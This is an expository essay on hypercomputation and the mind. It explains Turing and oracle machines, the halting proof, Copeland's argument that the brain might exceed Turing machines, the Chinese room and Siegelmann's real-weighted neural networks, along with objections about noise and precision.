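# Hypercomputation and the mind: could thinking exceed what a Turing machine can compute?

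## What is hypercomputation, and what does the Church-Turing thesis leave open?

Hypercomputation is the computation of a function that no Turing machine can compute. A Turing machine is an idealised device that follows a finite program, reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape, and it can compute anything an ordinary digital computer can. A hypercomputer, real or imagined, would therefore do something that no digital computer could do, even with unlimited memory and time. Logicians have studied such systems in theory since the 1930s. Philosophers of mind took them up in the 1990s, when B. Jack Copeland, a philosopher and historian of computing in New Zealand, began to argue that nothing known rules out the brain being a hypercomputer. Selmer Bringsjord, an American logician and AI researcher, argues that human minds do exceed Turing machines. Both positions depend on exactly what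 mathematicians proved in the 1930s.

### Turing machines and effective methods

Alan Turing described his machines in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite alphabet, and a head that rests over one square at a time. The machine is always in one of finitely many internal states, and a table of instructions determines what it does next for each combination of state and symbol. Copeland, in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, lists six basic operations: moving the tape left, moving it right, reading a symbol, writing a symbol, changing state, and halting.

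A Turing machine that tests whether a number is even needs only two working states. The number is written on the tape as a row of 1s. The machine moves along the row, switching between "even so far" and "odd so far" at each 1, and at the first blank square it writes the answer and halts. A function is Turing-computable if a single Turing machine can compute the correct value for every input in finitely many steps. A function here is any pairing of each input with one output, whether or not anyone has a way to find that output.

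Since a program is a finite list of instructions, one can code it as a number and write that number on another machine's tape. Turing used this to design a universal machine, which takes the number of any Turing machine and an input, and simulates that machine step by step on that input.

Turing modeled his machine on a human computer, which in 1936 meant a clerk who calculated by rote. The clerk followed an effective method, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions. The method consists of finitely many exact instructions; it produces the result in finitely many steps if carried out without error; a human can carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil; and it requires no insight, intuition or ingenuity. Long multiplication meets these conditions, and so does a method that would need more paper than the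 world contains, because a human only has to be able to carry it out in principle.

### The halting function

Most functions on the whole numbers have no program that computes them. The possible programs can be numbered in a list, but an argument by Georg Cantor shows that there are too many functions to list. This proves that some functions can't be computed by a Turing machine, but it doesn't identify one. The standard example is the halting function, *H*. *H*(*x*, *y*) is 1 if *x* is the number of a Turing machine that eventually halts when started on input *y*, and 0 otherwise.

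The usual proof that no Turing machine computes *H* is short. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set it out in a paragraph. Suppose that some Turing machine *h* does compute it. Then one can build a machine *q* that works as follows:

1. Given a number *x*, *q* runs *h* on the pair (*x*, *x*), to find out whether machine *x* halts when started on its own number.
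2. If the value is 1, *q* goes into an endless loop.
3. If the value is 0, *q* halts.

A Turing machine can copy a number, loop and halt, so *q* is itself a Turing machine and has a number, say *k*. If *q* halts when started on *k*, then *H*(*k*, *k*) is 1, and by step 2 *q* loops. If it never halts, then *H*(*k*, *k*) is 0, and by step 3 *q* halts. Both cases are contradictory, so *q* cannot exist, and neither can *h*.

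Logicians call this a diagonal argument. It can be drawn as a grid with a row for every machine, a column for every input, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for halting or not halting. The machine *q* reverses the entries on the diagonal, so it differs from the machine in each row *x* at column *x* and cannot match any row.

Turing proved closely related problems unsolvable in his 1936 paper, which textbooks usually credit with the result, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that the paper contains neither the halting problem nor this proof. Stephen Kleene published the argument in 1952, and Martin Davis, later a leading critic of hypercomputation, named the halting problem in 1958.

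The halting function is 1 for a machine that eventually stops and 0 for one that never does. We can confirm any 1 by running the machine until it stops. The difficulty is only with the 0s, because no amount of waiting distinguishes a machine that will never stop from one that has not stopped yet.

The proof also has a limit that matters for claims about real systems. Every function with finitely many inputs is Turing-computable, because a program can store the answers in a table. Enderton (2011), in *Computability Theory*, makes this point for finite sets of numbers, and it also holds for the halting function when restricted to finitely many inputs, such as the first million pairs (*x*, *y*). Some list of a million 0s and 1s gives the correct values, and some program contains that list. Perhaps nobody can tell which list is right, but computability requires only that the program exist. Enderton's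 example is a function that returns 1 for every input if Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is true, and 0 for every input if it is false. We can be sure this function is computable without knowing whether the conjecture is true, because one of two trivial programs computes it.

Any finite record of inputs and outputs could also have come from some Turing machine, so a hypercomputer can exceed Turing machines only by computing a function with an infinite domain.

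### Three theses that are easy to confuse

The halting proof shows that no Turing machine can compute the halting function. The conclusion that no human clerk could calculate it by rote requires a further premise, the Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church put forward independently. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, state the historical version as the claim that every function an idealised human computer can compute is Turing-computable. This idealised person never gets bored, dies or runs out of paper, but has no extra insight.

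There is good evidence for the Church-Turing thesis. Several definitions of calculability that looked quite different turned out to cover the same functions, and in decades of searching no one has found an accepted counterexample. Turing also argued directly from the limitations of a human clerk. A clerk takes in only so many symbols at a glance, alters one at a time, and has finitely many relevant states of mind, and a Turing machine can imitate anyone with these limitations. Copeland and Shagrir think the evidence is more than sufficient, although it falls short of mathematical proof, and a defender of hypercomputation can accept all of it.

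The maximality thesis is the claim that every function any machine can generate can be calculated by an effective method. The Church-Turing thesis is only that a Turing machine can compute whatever a clerk can calculate by such a method. It therefore neither implies nor rules out a machine that could do what no clerk could, whereas the maximality thesis rules one out.

The evidence for the Church-Turing thesis doesn't carry over to machines in general either. Robin Gandy, a logician who had worked with Turing, observed that the assumption that symbols are printed one at a time is about human beings, and that a parallel machine might print any number at once. The definitions of computability agree with one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they were analyses of the effective method, so their agreement bears only on what people can calculate by rote. This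 is a reply to Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, who in 1980 took the agreement to show that all general notions of mechanism coincide.

Gandy argued that discrete, deterministic machines can compute only what a Turing machine can. His argument makes assumptions about physics, including that a machine's parts have a minimum size and its signals a maximum speed, and it doesn't cover continuous systems. Arguing from physical premises seems the right way to establish a limit on machines, but it requires adding a lot to the Church-Turing thesis.

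The still broader simulation thesis is that a Turing machine can simulate any precisely describable system, including the brain. The mistake here is to treat a precise description as an effective method. The halting function can be defined precisely in one sentence, yet no Turing machine can compute it. An imaginary system whose outputs followed that function would be precisely describable, but no Turing machine could simulate it, so the thesis is false if it covers every conceivable system.

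The thesis becomes a claim about the laws of physics when it is restricted to systems that exist. Ord's 2002 survey, *Hypercomputation*, distinguishes several such claims by whether they cover every process in the universe or only those that people could harness for calculation. The two kinds of claim differ because a universe might contain processes beyond Turing machines that nobody could use. A Turing machine cannot represent an arbitrary real number exactly, so some versions require only that it can simulate systems with continuous quantities to any chosen degree of accuracy. Copeland and Shagrir judged in 2019 that nobody knows whether any of the main physical versions is true, and *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) repeats that judgment.

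### Turing's oracle machines

Turing himself described a machine more powerful than a Turing machine in the doctoral thesis he wrote under Church in 1938 and published in 1939. He supposed that "some unspecified means" were available for solving a class of problems that his ordinary machines could not solve. He called this means "a kind of oracle" and said nothing about its nature except that it "cannot be a machine". Scholars still disagree about what he meant by that phrase.

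An oracle machine, or O-machine, is a Turing machine with an added basic operation that returns values of a function no Turing machine can compute. In Copeland's account, the program writes the input on the tape, puts a special marker symbol at each end, and then puts the machine into the call state. In a single step, the oracle takes the marked input and puts the machine into the 1-state if the function's value is 1 or the 0-state if it is 0. The oracle writes nothing on the tape, and the program continues from either state with ordinary instructions.

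An O-machine whose oracle returns values of the halting function could settle Goldbach's conjecture. A Turing-machine program can check the even numbers above 2 in order and halt if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The O-machine marks that program's number and a blank input on its tape and enters the call state. If it then enters the 0-state, the search never ends and the conjecture is true. Some Turing machine also prints this one answer, but no single Turing machine gives the right answer for every search of this kind.

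The diagonal argument does not rule out the O-machine. Suppose we use it to build a new machine as before, which calls the oracle on (*x*, *x*), loops if the answer is 1 and halts if it is 0. This machine also has a number, say *r*. But *H* concerns only Turing machines, and the new machine is not one, so *H*(*r*, *r*) is 0 by definition. The machine therefore halts when started on *r*, and there is no contradiction.

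No O-machine can solve the halting problem for all machines with the same oracle. If one could, reversing its verdicts would give another machine with that oracle that halts on its own number exactly if it does not, which is a contradiction. Turing proved a result of this form in the 1939 paper. A machine with a stronger oracle could solve this halting problem, but not the one for machines with that stronger oracle, so the hierarchy of oracles has no top. Ord and Kieu, in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*, conclude more generally that a contradiction arises only where a type of machine could compute the diagonal function for its own type.

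### Accelerating Turing machines

An oracle is a black box, and a sceptic may wonder whether any mechanism inside it could be coherent. One answer is the accelerating Turing machine, which performs each step in half the time of the one before. Copeland's *Accelerating Turing Machines* traces the idea to Bertrand Russell, Ralph Blake and Hermann Weyl, who each imagined such a process. The machine's program and tape can be ordinary, because Turing's definition doesn't limit how long a step lasts.

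Let the first step take one moment, the second half a moment, the third a quarter. The time taken by the first *n* steps is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

This is less than 2 for every *n*, so all of the infinitely many steps are finished by the time two moments have passed.

To obtain *H*(*x*, *y*), the accelerating machine first writes 0 on a reserved square of the tape, the answer square. It then simulates machine *x* on input *y*, as a universal machine would. If the simulated machine halts, the accelerating machine goes back to the answer square, changes the 0 to 1, and halts. If the simulated machine runs for ever, the 0 stays. After two moments, an observer can read the value of the halting function from the square. A 0 shows that the simulated machine never halts, which the observer could not establish by waiting through any finite number of steps.

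In 1954 the philosopher James Thomson argued that no one could complete an infinite series of tasks. He imagined a lamp being switched on and off at ever shorter intervals for two minutes, and asked whether it would be on or off at the end. Both answers seemed impossible. Paul Benacerraf replied that the instructions fix the lamp's state at every instant before the two minutes are up but not at the two-minute mark itself, so either answer is consistent with them. Thomson later called his own argument worthless. The accelerating machine's answer square is less problematic than the lamp because its symbol changes at most once. We must still assume that an untouched symbol stays put, and explain where the head has gone. For a related machine that prints all the digits of π, Copeland says that the head, having sped up without bound, is nowhere in the universe.

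It is harder to explain how this device can have a Turing machine's program and yet deliver a function that no Turing machine computes. Copeland resolves this by distinguishing two senses of "compute". In the internal sense, a machine produces the value and then halts or otherwise indicates that it has finished. In the external sense, it only has to display the value at a set place after a set time. The halting proof concerns the internal sense, because *q* has to act on *h*'s result after *h* has finished. When the right answer is 0, the accelerating machine never finishes in that sense, and its program contains no step that comes after infinitely many others, so only someone with a clock can tell that the 0 is final.

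*Hypercomputation* (2012) reports that Oron Shagrir therefore objects that the machine has no state to mark the end of its computation. One can accept the objection and say instead that the larger system of machine, clock and observer computes the halting function. That system is still a hypercomputer, and nobody has derived a contradiction from its description.

The accelerating machine thus refutes the maximality thesis if "any machine" means any conceivable machine. It does not settle whether the thesis holds for machines that obey the actual laws of physics, because its steps must become arbitrarily short. Other schemes would use relativity to give a computer infinite running time, but Borsten and Kim (2026) argue in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* that quantum effects defeat these too.

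## How does Copeland argue that the mind might be an oracle machine?

Copeland starts from three positions on the mind and computation that the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird distinguished in 1987. The first is that the brain is a computer, equivalent to some Turing machine. The second is that the brain is not a computer but a Turing machine can simulate it perfectly, as many people suppose one could simulate a hurricane or the digestion of a pizza. The third is that no computing machine can simulate all of the brain's cognitive activity. Johnson-Laird thought the only alternative to these was that science cannot explain consciousness.

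Copeland replies that the list is incomplete. An O-machine, he argues, is also a computing machine, since even with its oracle it follows a finite program step by step. The brain might be an O-machine, or it might be some other kind of system that only an O-machine could simulate. With these two additions there are five hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Is the brain a computing machine? | What could simulate its cognitive activity? |
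|---|---|---|
| The brain is equivalent to a Turing machine | Yes | A Turing machine |
| The brain is like the hurricane | No | A Turing machine |
| The brain is beyond simulation | No | No computing machine |
| The brain is an O-machine | Yes | An O-machine, but no Turing machine |
| The brain is not an O-machine, but an O-machine could simulate it | No | An O-machine, but no Turing machine |

Both additions depend on counting an O-machine as a computing machine. Copeland and Sylvan, in *Beyond the Universal Turing Machine*, maintain that all computation starts from operations the machine simply has, which answers a possible objection that an O-machine is given its hardest answers by the oracle. A Turing machine builds addition out of reading, writing and moving, but it doesn't build reading out of anything simpler. On their view, a function is computable only relative to some set of basic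 operations, and the set Turing chose in 1936 has no special status.

The word "computable" on its own then excludes nothing, because every function on the whole numbers is computable relative to some oracle. Copeland accepts this in *The Broad Conception of Computation* but says that two substantial questions remain: what a person can compute with pencil and paper, and what machines could compute under the actual laws of physics. Turing's operations have a special status for the question about people, since a clerk can perform them, but they would have the same status for machines only if physics allowed no stronger operations.

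The hypothesis also requires idealising the brain. A real brain dies, and if it has only finitely many possible states, a Turing machine could simulate it from a finite table. Copeland therefore sets aside mortality and other limits he regards as inessential, much as we ignore a laptop's finite memory when we call it a universal machine. He adds that there might be no way to fill in the table except by running the system itself. In that case, the best account of the system's design could still be that it computes, as far as its resources allow, a function that no Turing machine can compute.

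### The Church-Turing fallacy

Many philosophers believed that Church and Turing had ruled out both O-machine hypotheses. Copeland says they committed the Church-Turing fallacy, which is to infer from the Church-Turing thesis, or from a theorem of Church or Turing, that a Turing machine can simulate the brain.

The American philosopher John Searle drew this inference in 1992. He took Church's thesis to mean that a digital computer can simulate anything one can describe precisely enough as a set of steps. He assumed that some description of the brain meets this condition, and concluded that a computer can trivially simulate the brain, just as it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. But the thesis itself covers only steps that a clerk could carry out by rote. Copeland points out that an O-machine's program is also a precise set of steps, so Searle's version would imply that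 a Turing machine can simulate an O-machine, which the halting proof rules out.

The philosophers of neuroscience Paul and Patricia Churchland reached the same conclusion from Church's thesis in 1983. In 1990 they also credited Turing with showing that a standard computer, given the right program and enough memory and time, can compute any rule-governed function, which they took to include every systematic pattern of responses to an environment. Turing's results imply the opposite, since a creature whose responses followed the halting function would be perfectly systematic, yet no Turing machine can compute that function.

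One could defend the Churchlands by taking "rule-governed" to mean governed by a rule that a clerk could follow. Their claim would then amount to the Church-Turing thesis, which is probably true. They would still need a separate reason to think that the brain's responses follow such a rule.

Critics and advocates of AI made the same assumption. Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic, held that a universal Turing machine can reproduce any process that can be formalised as instructions for manipulating discrete elements. Allen Newell, an advocate, argued that a universal machine with the right instructions can become any other system, and therefore a generally intelligent one. Copeland points out that a universal machine can imitate only systems whose behaviour is Turing-computable, so Newell's argument also needs the premise that intelligent behaviour is Turing-computable. That premise may well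 be true, but it does not follow from anything Turing or Church proved.

Exposing a fallacy in an argument does not show that its conclusion is false. Copeland offers no evidence that the brain is an O-machine, and claims only that the question is empirical. He does remark that only a small minority of the functions on the whole numbers are Turing-computable, so there are many lawlike patterns that physical processes could follow and no Turing machine could compute. This is a reason to think such processes are possible, but very little reason to think they are likely, since almost all uncomputable functions have no finite definition and physicists work with laws they can write down.

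### Does the Chinese room argument reach an O-machine?

Searle has a separate argument, first published in 1980, against the view that running a program could be enough for a mind. He imagines a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook, which is a program for answering questions in Chinese. The person receives questions written in Chinese, manipulates the symbols as the rulebook directs, and sends out sensible answers in Chinese. Since the person has run the whole program without understanding any Chinese, Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

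Copeland thinks that Searle's Chinese room argument fails against the O-machine hypothesis. The argument depends on a person who can carry out every operation in the program by rote. A person can do this for a Turing machine, because Turing modeled the machine's operations on those of a human clerk. But if a person could also work out the oracle's answers by rote, then by the Church-Turing thesis a Turing machine could compute them, which contradicts the definition of an oracle. So nobody could run the O-machine's whole program by hand, and Searle has no example of a person who runs it without understanding.

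A defender of Searle might add an oracle to the Chinese room. The clerk writes a string of symbols on a slip, feeds it into a box on the wall, and reads off a 1 or a 0. The clerk still understands no Chinese, but he is only part of the system that runs the program, and the understanding might belong to the whole system. Critics made the same reply to the original argument, and Searle answered that the clerk could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that nothing in the system lay outside him. His defender can't give that answer here, because the clerk can't memorise the box's operation as a set of rules. It does seem odd that a box which returns one binary digit at a time should make the difference between understanding Chinese and not understanding it, but that is an intuition about the box, which the clerk's ignorance doesn't support.

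Searle's conclusion can also be restated without the clerk. Programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and form alone is not enough for content, so a program alone is not enough for a mind. This argument covers O-machines too, because their programs are as formal as any other. But it depends on the premise that form is not enough for content, and Searle cites the Chinese room as his proof of that. Copeland says the Chinese room cannot establish this premise in general, even if it is true.

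Searle's premise can be defended on other grounds. One is that the same pattern of symbols could stand for moves in a chess game or entries in a payroll, and nothing in the pattern determines which. An oracle gives a machine more computing power but doesn't connect its symbols to chess or payrolls, so anyone who finds this argument convincing for Turing machines should find it equally convincing for O-machines. Someone who thinks that causal links with the world supply the missing content can say the same about both kinds of machine. Copeland has therefore defeated one famous argument for the premise, but the premise could still be true.

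In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci instead try to bring back the clerk by imagining Searle speeding up like an accelerating Turing machine. In this "Zeus room" he can produce the oracle's answers by hand, and they say that the extra speed "makes no difference with respect to true understanding".

Copeland replies that they have described the story in far too little detail. If the clerk races along an endless tape, he may, like the head of the accelerating machine, end up nowhere in the universe. The program may also consult the oracle twice, or infinitely often, and he must somehow be ready to start again. For the argument to work, he must be present and still ignorant of Chinese after all the work, and we must be able to know that he is.

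Bringsjord and colleagues could stipulate that he is back at his desk after two minutes, and Benacerraf's treatment of Thomson's lamp suggests that this would not be contradictory. But consistency isn't enough for their purpose. The original thought experiment is persuasive because we know what following instructions by rote is like, and we can be fairly sure that it wouldn't teach anyone Chinese. We have no comparable knowledge of a person who has just completed infinitely many steps, so stipulating that he understands nothing would assume what the argument was supposed to show.

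Copeland adds that anyone defending the general claim about symbol manipulation must cover every machine in the hierarchy of oracles, including those far above the halting function. That is fair if the claim is that no symbol manipulation could ever suffice for a mind. Someone who wants only to refute the hypothesis that the brain has an oracle for the halting function could ignore the higher levels, but would still have to explain how we know what the accelerated clerk understands.

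### Narrow and wide mechanism

Copeland wants to widen mechanism, the view that the mind is a machine. In his article *Narrow versus Wide Mechanism* (2000) he separated two versions of it. Narrow mechanism is the view that the mind is a machine that a Turing machine can simulate. Wide mechanism is the view that the mind is a machine, which leaves open whether a Turing machine can simulate it. (He sometimes uses "wide mechanism" more specifically, for the hypothesis that the brain is an O-machine.)

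Once we distinguish wide mechanism from narrow mechanism, two common inferences fail. A mechanist can't argue that because the mind is a machine, a Turing machine must be able to simulate it. An opponent who showed that no Turing machine could simulate the mind would refute only narrow mechanism. If the brain were an O-machine built from ordinary matter, wide mechanism would be true and narrow mechanism false.

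If the mind were an O-machine, that would also vindicate functionalism, according to Copeland. Functionalists hold that something is a mental state because of its role in a system, meaning its relations to inputs, outputs and other states, whatever the system is made of. The description of an O-machine, like that of a Turing machine, specifies its states and operations but doesn't specify its hardware. If such a description captured how the mind works, a psychologist could study the mind's organisation without first deciding what it was made of. A computational theory of mind would survive too, in a broader form that includes some basic mental operations no Turing machine can carry out.

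"Vindicate" is a little strong. Even if the brain has a certain functional organisation, it doesn't follow that anything else with that organisation would have a mind, and Searle would deny that it follows for O-machines, as he does for ordinary computers. But the hypothesis does show that functionalism doesn't depend on Turing machines. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had tied the two together by proposing, as a constraint on psychological theories, that a Turing machine can carry out any mental process that one can define functionally as an operation on symbols. Copeland objects that returning a value of the halting function is a well-defined operation on symbols, so Fodor's constraint would rule out in advance something that might be true.

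### What would an oracle explain?

Putting a black box such as an oracle in the brain can look like giving up on explanation. Daniel Dennett raised a similar worry in 1978, before the debate about hypercomputation began. He argued that a psychological theory must eventually break the mind down into parts so simple that their tasks require no intelligence. Otherwise the theory explains intelligence by positing a homunculus, a little intelligent agent inside the head. Dennett thought this condition guaranteed that an effective method could perform the simplest tasks.

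Copeland accepts the condition but denies that it has this consequence. He describes an imaginary device that represents numbers by exact quantities of electric charge. Given charges for two numbers *x* and *y*, it reverses the sign of *y*, adds the result to *x*, and prints 1 if the total is zero, which means the numbers are equal, and 0 otherwise. No Turing machine can do this for every pair of numbers, even when it has programs that generate their digits. If it compares the digits one by one, it will eventually find any difference, but if the numbers are equal it will never stop, and no cleverer method works in every case. The device needs unlimited precision, which may be physically impossible. But it needs no intelligence, since it only adds charges and tests for zero, so a mindless process could in principle do what no effective method can.

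This removes the homunculus, but the hypothesis still explains very little. The claim that the brain contains an oracle doesn't specify a function or a mechanism, and it predicts no particular behaviour. Copeland's best defence is that Turing's papers of 1936 and 1939 didn't explain how the basic operations of Turing machines or oracle machines would work, and that Turing realised he could build a universal machine only after he encountered electronic technology during the war.

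The comparison is weaker than it looks. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges (2007), in *Alan Turing*, notes that teleprinters and telephone exchanges already performed the simple operations of a Turing machine. The doubt in 1936 was about the size of a universal machine, which people joked would need the Albert Hall. Nobody can point to an existing device that does what an oracle does. At present the O-machine hypothesis is a placeholder for an explanation. That is enough for Copeland's claim that the possibility is open, but a psychologist would need much more for a theory of reasoning or memory. Copeland himself writes that we can't know how fruitful models of this kind would be until someone builds and studies them.

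### The dispute over Turing

In 1999 Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, a fellow philosopher in New Zealand, brought O-machines to a wide audience in *Scientific American*. *Alan Turing's Forgotten Ideas in Computer Science* presented the O-machine as a neglected idea of Turing's about what machines might do. Hodges attacked the article fiercely in *Machines and Oracles*. He complained that it mentioned only Turing's doctoral thesis, although Turing had published the work in 1939 and Martin Davis had reprinted it in a well-known collection in 1965. His main objection was that the whole point of the oracle is to be a "non-mechanical" element in a piece of logic. Davis also rejected the idea that Turing had been proposing a new kind of computer.

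The original text favours Hodges's account of Turing's purpose. *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* introduces the oracle in a short section headed "A type of problem which is not number-theoretic". Turing used "number-theoretic" for statements that some checkable property holds of infinitely many whole numbers, for example that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. To find a problem outside this class, he imagined machines with an oracle for all number-theoretic problems and used his 1936 argument to obtain a problem that even they could not solve. This argument does not require that anyone build an oracle or find one in nature.

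Copeland quotes Turing's refusal to go into the nature of the oracle but leaves out the end of the sentence, where Turing adds that it "cannot be a machine". Readers need those words to judge Copeland's interpretation, although they are less decisive than they seem. Earlier in the same work, Turing explained a mechanical process as one that a machine could carry out, and identified what such processes can calculate with what his own machines can compute. If "machine" has that meaning here, he was only repeating that no Turing machine can do the oracle's job. He also called the oracle and the Turing machine together (an O-machine) "a new kind of machine". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Alan Turing*, Hodges answers that O-machines are only partly mechanical, like another type that Turing described in 1936, which stops and waits for a human to make a choice.

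The oracle also has a psychological interpretation. Much of Turing's 1939 work is about intuition, which lets a mathematician recognise that a statement is true even when a given formal system cannot prove it. Max Newman, who taught Turing logic, later compared the oracle to a mathematician "having an idea". Hodges warns against equating the two, because the oracle would at once settle questions about every Turing machine, which no human can do.

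By the end of the war Turing had changed his view of the mind and no longer appealed to uncomputable steps of intuition. In 1947 he argued that mathematicians make mistakes, and that a machine that is allowed to make mistakes could be intelligent too. In 1948 he classified the brain as a continuous machine but thought one could probably treat it as discrete. In the paper that introduced his imitation game, Turing (1950) considered the objection that the nervous system is continuous, so a tiny error about the size of one nerve impulse could lead to a large error about the next. He replied that a digital computer making suitable random choices could imitate the effect well enough. Hodges interprets these writings as presenting a wholly computable model of the mind.

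Turing was more cautious a year later, in a 1951 BBC radio talk. He argued that if the brain is a sort of machine, a suitably programmed digital computer will behave like a brain, but he listed assumptions that one could reasonably challenge. One was that the brain's behaviour is "in principle predictable by calculation". He added that nobody knew how to do this calculation, and that according to the physicist Arthur Eddington, quantum indeterminacy made it impossible even in theory.

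Copeland drew attention to this remark, and Hodges agrees that it matters but finds no sign of oracles in it. The worry Turing reported was about chance, and random behavior alone would not make a brain compute the halting function. Hodges thinks Turing probably hoped to close the gap, since he went on to look for a new version of quantum mechanics. Still, in the talk Turing treats the simulation of the brain as dependent on an assumption about physics, as Copeland thinks everyone should.

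Even if Hodges is right on every historical point, and Turing regarded the oracle purely as a tool of logic and the brain as computable, Searle's inference from Church's thesis is still invalid. The case against it uses only the definition of an effective method, the proof that no Turing machine computes the halting function, and the fact that one can describe an O-machine without contradiction. Turing's remark that an oracle cannot be a machine doesn't affect this either. We can drop the word "machine" and ask whether any physical process in the brain returns values of a function that is not Turing-computable, and the answer doesn't depend on what Turing meant in 1939.

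## Could a brain hypercompute, and could anyone tell?

If the brain is an O-machine, some part of it must act as the oracle. The most fully developed candidate is a network of neurons whose connection strengths are exact real numbers. The computer scientist Hava Siegelmann and the mathematician Eduardo Sontag proved in 1994 that such networks can compute functions that no Turing machine can.

### Networks with real-valued weights

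*Neural and Super-Turing Computing* (Siegelmann 2003) describes a network with a fixed, finite number of neurons, each holding a value between 0 and 1. At each time step, every neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and takes the total as its new value. A total below 0 counts as 0, and a total above 1 counts as 1. The network's input and output are strings of 0s and 1s.

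The network's power depends on the kind of numbers used as weights. If they are whole numbers, every neuron holds exactly 0 or 1, so the network has only finitely many states and is weaker than a Turing machine. If they are fractions, the network can do everything a Turing machine can, because a single neuron can store a string of any length. Costa and Leong (2013), in *The ARNN model relativises P = NP and P ≠ NP*, give a base-4 code that writes the bit 0 as the digit 1 and the bit 1 as the digit 3. The string 10 then becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. To read the first bit, the network multiplies by 4 and subtracts 2, which gives 5/4, and the upper limit reduces this to 1. To delete that bit, it calculates 4 × 13/16 − 3 = 1/4, which is the code for the remaining string, 0. Two neurons used this way can hold the tape to the left and right of a Turing machine's head. Siegelmann and Sontag found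 a network of 886 neurons that computes every Turing-computable function.

If one weight can be any real number, its infinitely many digits can hold answers that no program could produce, and the network can read them off by similar arithmetic. For any set of strings, some network of this kind can decide it, given enough time. Siegelmann also proved that in polynomial time, when the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length, these networks match a Turing machine that is given an advice string. The advice may be uncomputable, but it must be the same for all inputs of the same length, and its length must also be polynomial. This limits what the networks can decide, but they can still compute the halting function if the *n*th halting question is written as a row of *n* 1s, because one bit of advice for each length is then enough.

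In *Precision and Turing-computability* (2002), a message to an email list on the foundations of mathematics, Martin Davis objected that the networks merely compute computable functions of their weights: "Non-computable inputs produce non-computable outputs." A network gives uncomputable answers only because its weights already contain them. If the weights are computable real numbers, such as π or the square root of 2, the network can do no more than a Turing machine. Costa and Leong's later proof that one can treat the real weight as a conventional oracle supports this diagnosis. The network therefore doesn't explain how an oracle could work, although it suggests where in a brain to look for one.

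Siegelmann answers that nobody has to put the weight in. The planets' motion depends on the exact values of their masses and of the gravitational constant, whether or not we can measure them, and a synapse (a connection between neurons) might likewise have an exact strength that nobody chose. If physical quantities are continuous, that strength would almost certainly be uncomputable, since a number picked at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being computable, as Piccinini notes in *Real Numbers and Hypercomputation*.

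But an uncomputable weight would be an oracle for the halting function only if its digits encoded the answers to halting questions, and the digits of a weight that arose by chance would do no better at this than coin flips. A genome couldn't specify the right weight either, since it contains only a finite amount of information. Siegelmann suggests that a network could learn the digits as it needs them. However, a learning rule that a Turing machine can follow, applied to computable data, produces only computable weights. The uncomputable information would have to come from an oracle in the environment.

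### How many answers survive the noise?

Suppose some synapse has the right strength anyway, so that the *n*th binary digit of the strength answers the *n*th question in a fixed ordering of all halting questions. Suppose also that random disturbances hide any difference smaller than one part in 10¹⁰. Since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion and 2³⁴ is about 17 billion, only the first 33 digits can affect the rest of the brain. A Turing machine could store those 33 answers in a table and do just as well.

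Adding synapses doesn't help. Siegelmann puts the number of synaptic connections in the brain at 10¹⁴. If each one held 33 different answers, together they would form a finite table of 3.3 × 10¹⁵ answers, which would fill about 400 terabytes.

The same 33 digits could settle far more questions if they recorded how many of the first 8 billion have the answer 1, instead of recording individual answers. A machine could then run all 8 billion computations side by side until that many had halted, and conclude that the rest never would. This might take an unimaginably long time. But a Turing machine given the same 33 digits could do it too, so the synapse still gives the brain no power that a Turing machine lacks.

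Copeland and Proudfoot's article in *Scientific American* proposed a similar oracle made from a capacitor, with the answers encoded in the exact amount of charge. Hodges called this the most ludicrous proposal the magazine had ever aired. He objected that if the charge is a number of charged particles, it is a whole number and has no infinite string of digits. A capacitor holding 10¹⁰ surplus electrons could encode at most 33 answers. If the charge is a continuous quantity, quantum physics doesn't define it precisely enough, and Hodges compared measuring it to asking for the exact width of a cloud. He also saw no reason why any object should match the halting answers under one arbitrary way of numbering Turing machines.

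These objections seem to rule out building the capacitor. They matter less if the capacitor is only meant to show that an oracle is conceivable, which is how Copeland presents a similar machine in his academic work. In *Introduction to Hypercomputation* (2000), Copeland and Proudfoot call the building of such machines "a big if" and accept that the project may fail.

### Copeland's reply to the noise argument

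The figure of one part in 10¹⁰ is an illustration the philosopher David Chalmers gave in 1996. He argued that background noise washes out all detail beyond some level of precision. A Turing machine that approximates the brain's state slightly more finely than that will therefore perform as well as the brain reliably can.

Copeland has two replies. The first is that Siegelmann and Sontag's networks exceed Turing machines even with limited precision. This is true only in the sense that no step needs infinitely many digits. Siegelmann explains that the first *q* steps of a computation depend only on a number of digits proportional to *q*, so the number needed grows for as long as the computation runs. If noise hides everything after the 33rd digit, the network fails as soon as it needs the 34th.

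In his second reply, Copeland distinguishes the claim that precision is always finite from Chalmers's stronger assumption that it can never exceed some fixed level. Suppose that only the first claim is true, and that for each level of precision some Turing machine can simulate the brain. There may still be no effective method for finding the right program for each level. Every increase in precision might require a new mathematical insight. In that case, no single Turing machine could simulate the brain at all the levels it would pass through as the noise rose and fell.

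The logic is sound. The halting function behaves the same way. For every *n*, some program gives the first *n* answers correctly, but no program gives them all. However, the reply requires the brain to reach ever higher levels of precision without limit. If it never gets beyond level 33, there are only 33 programs to find, and one Turing machine can contain them all. As with any finite table, that machine exists even if nobody has an effective method for finding the programs.

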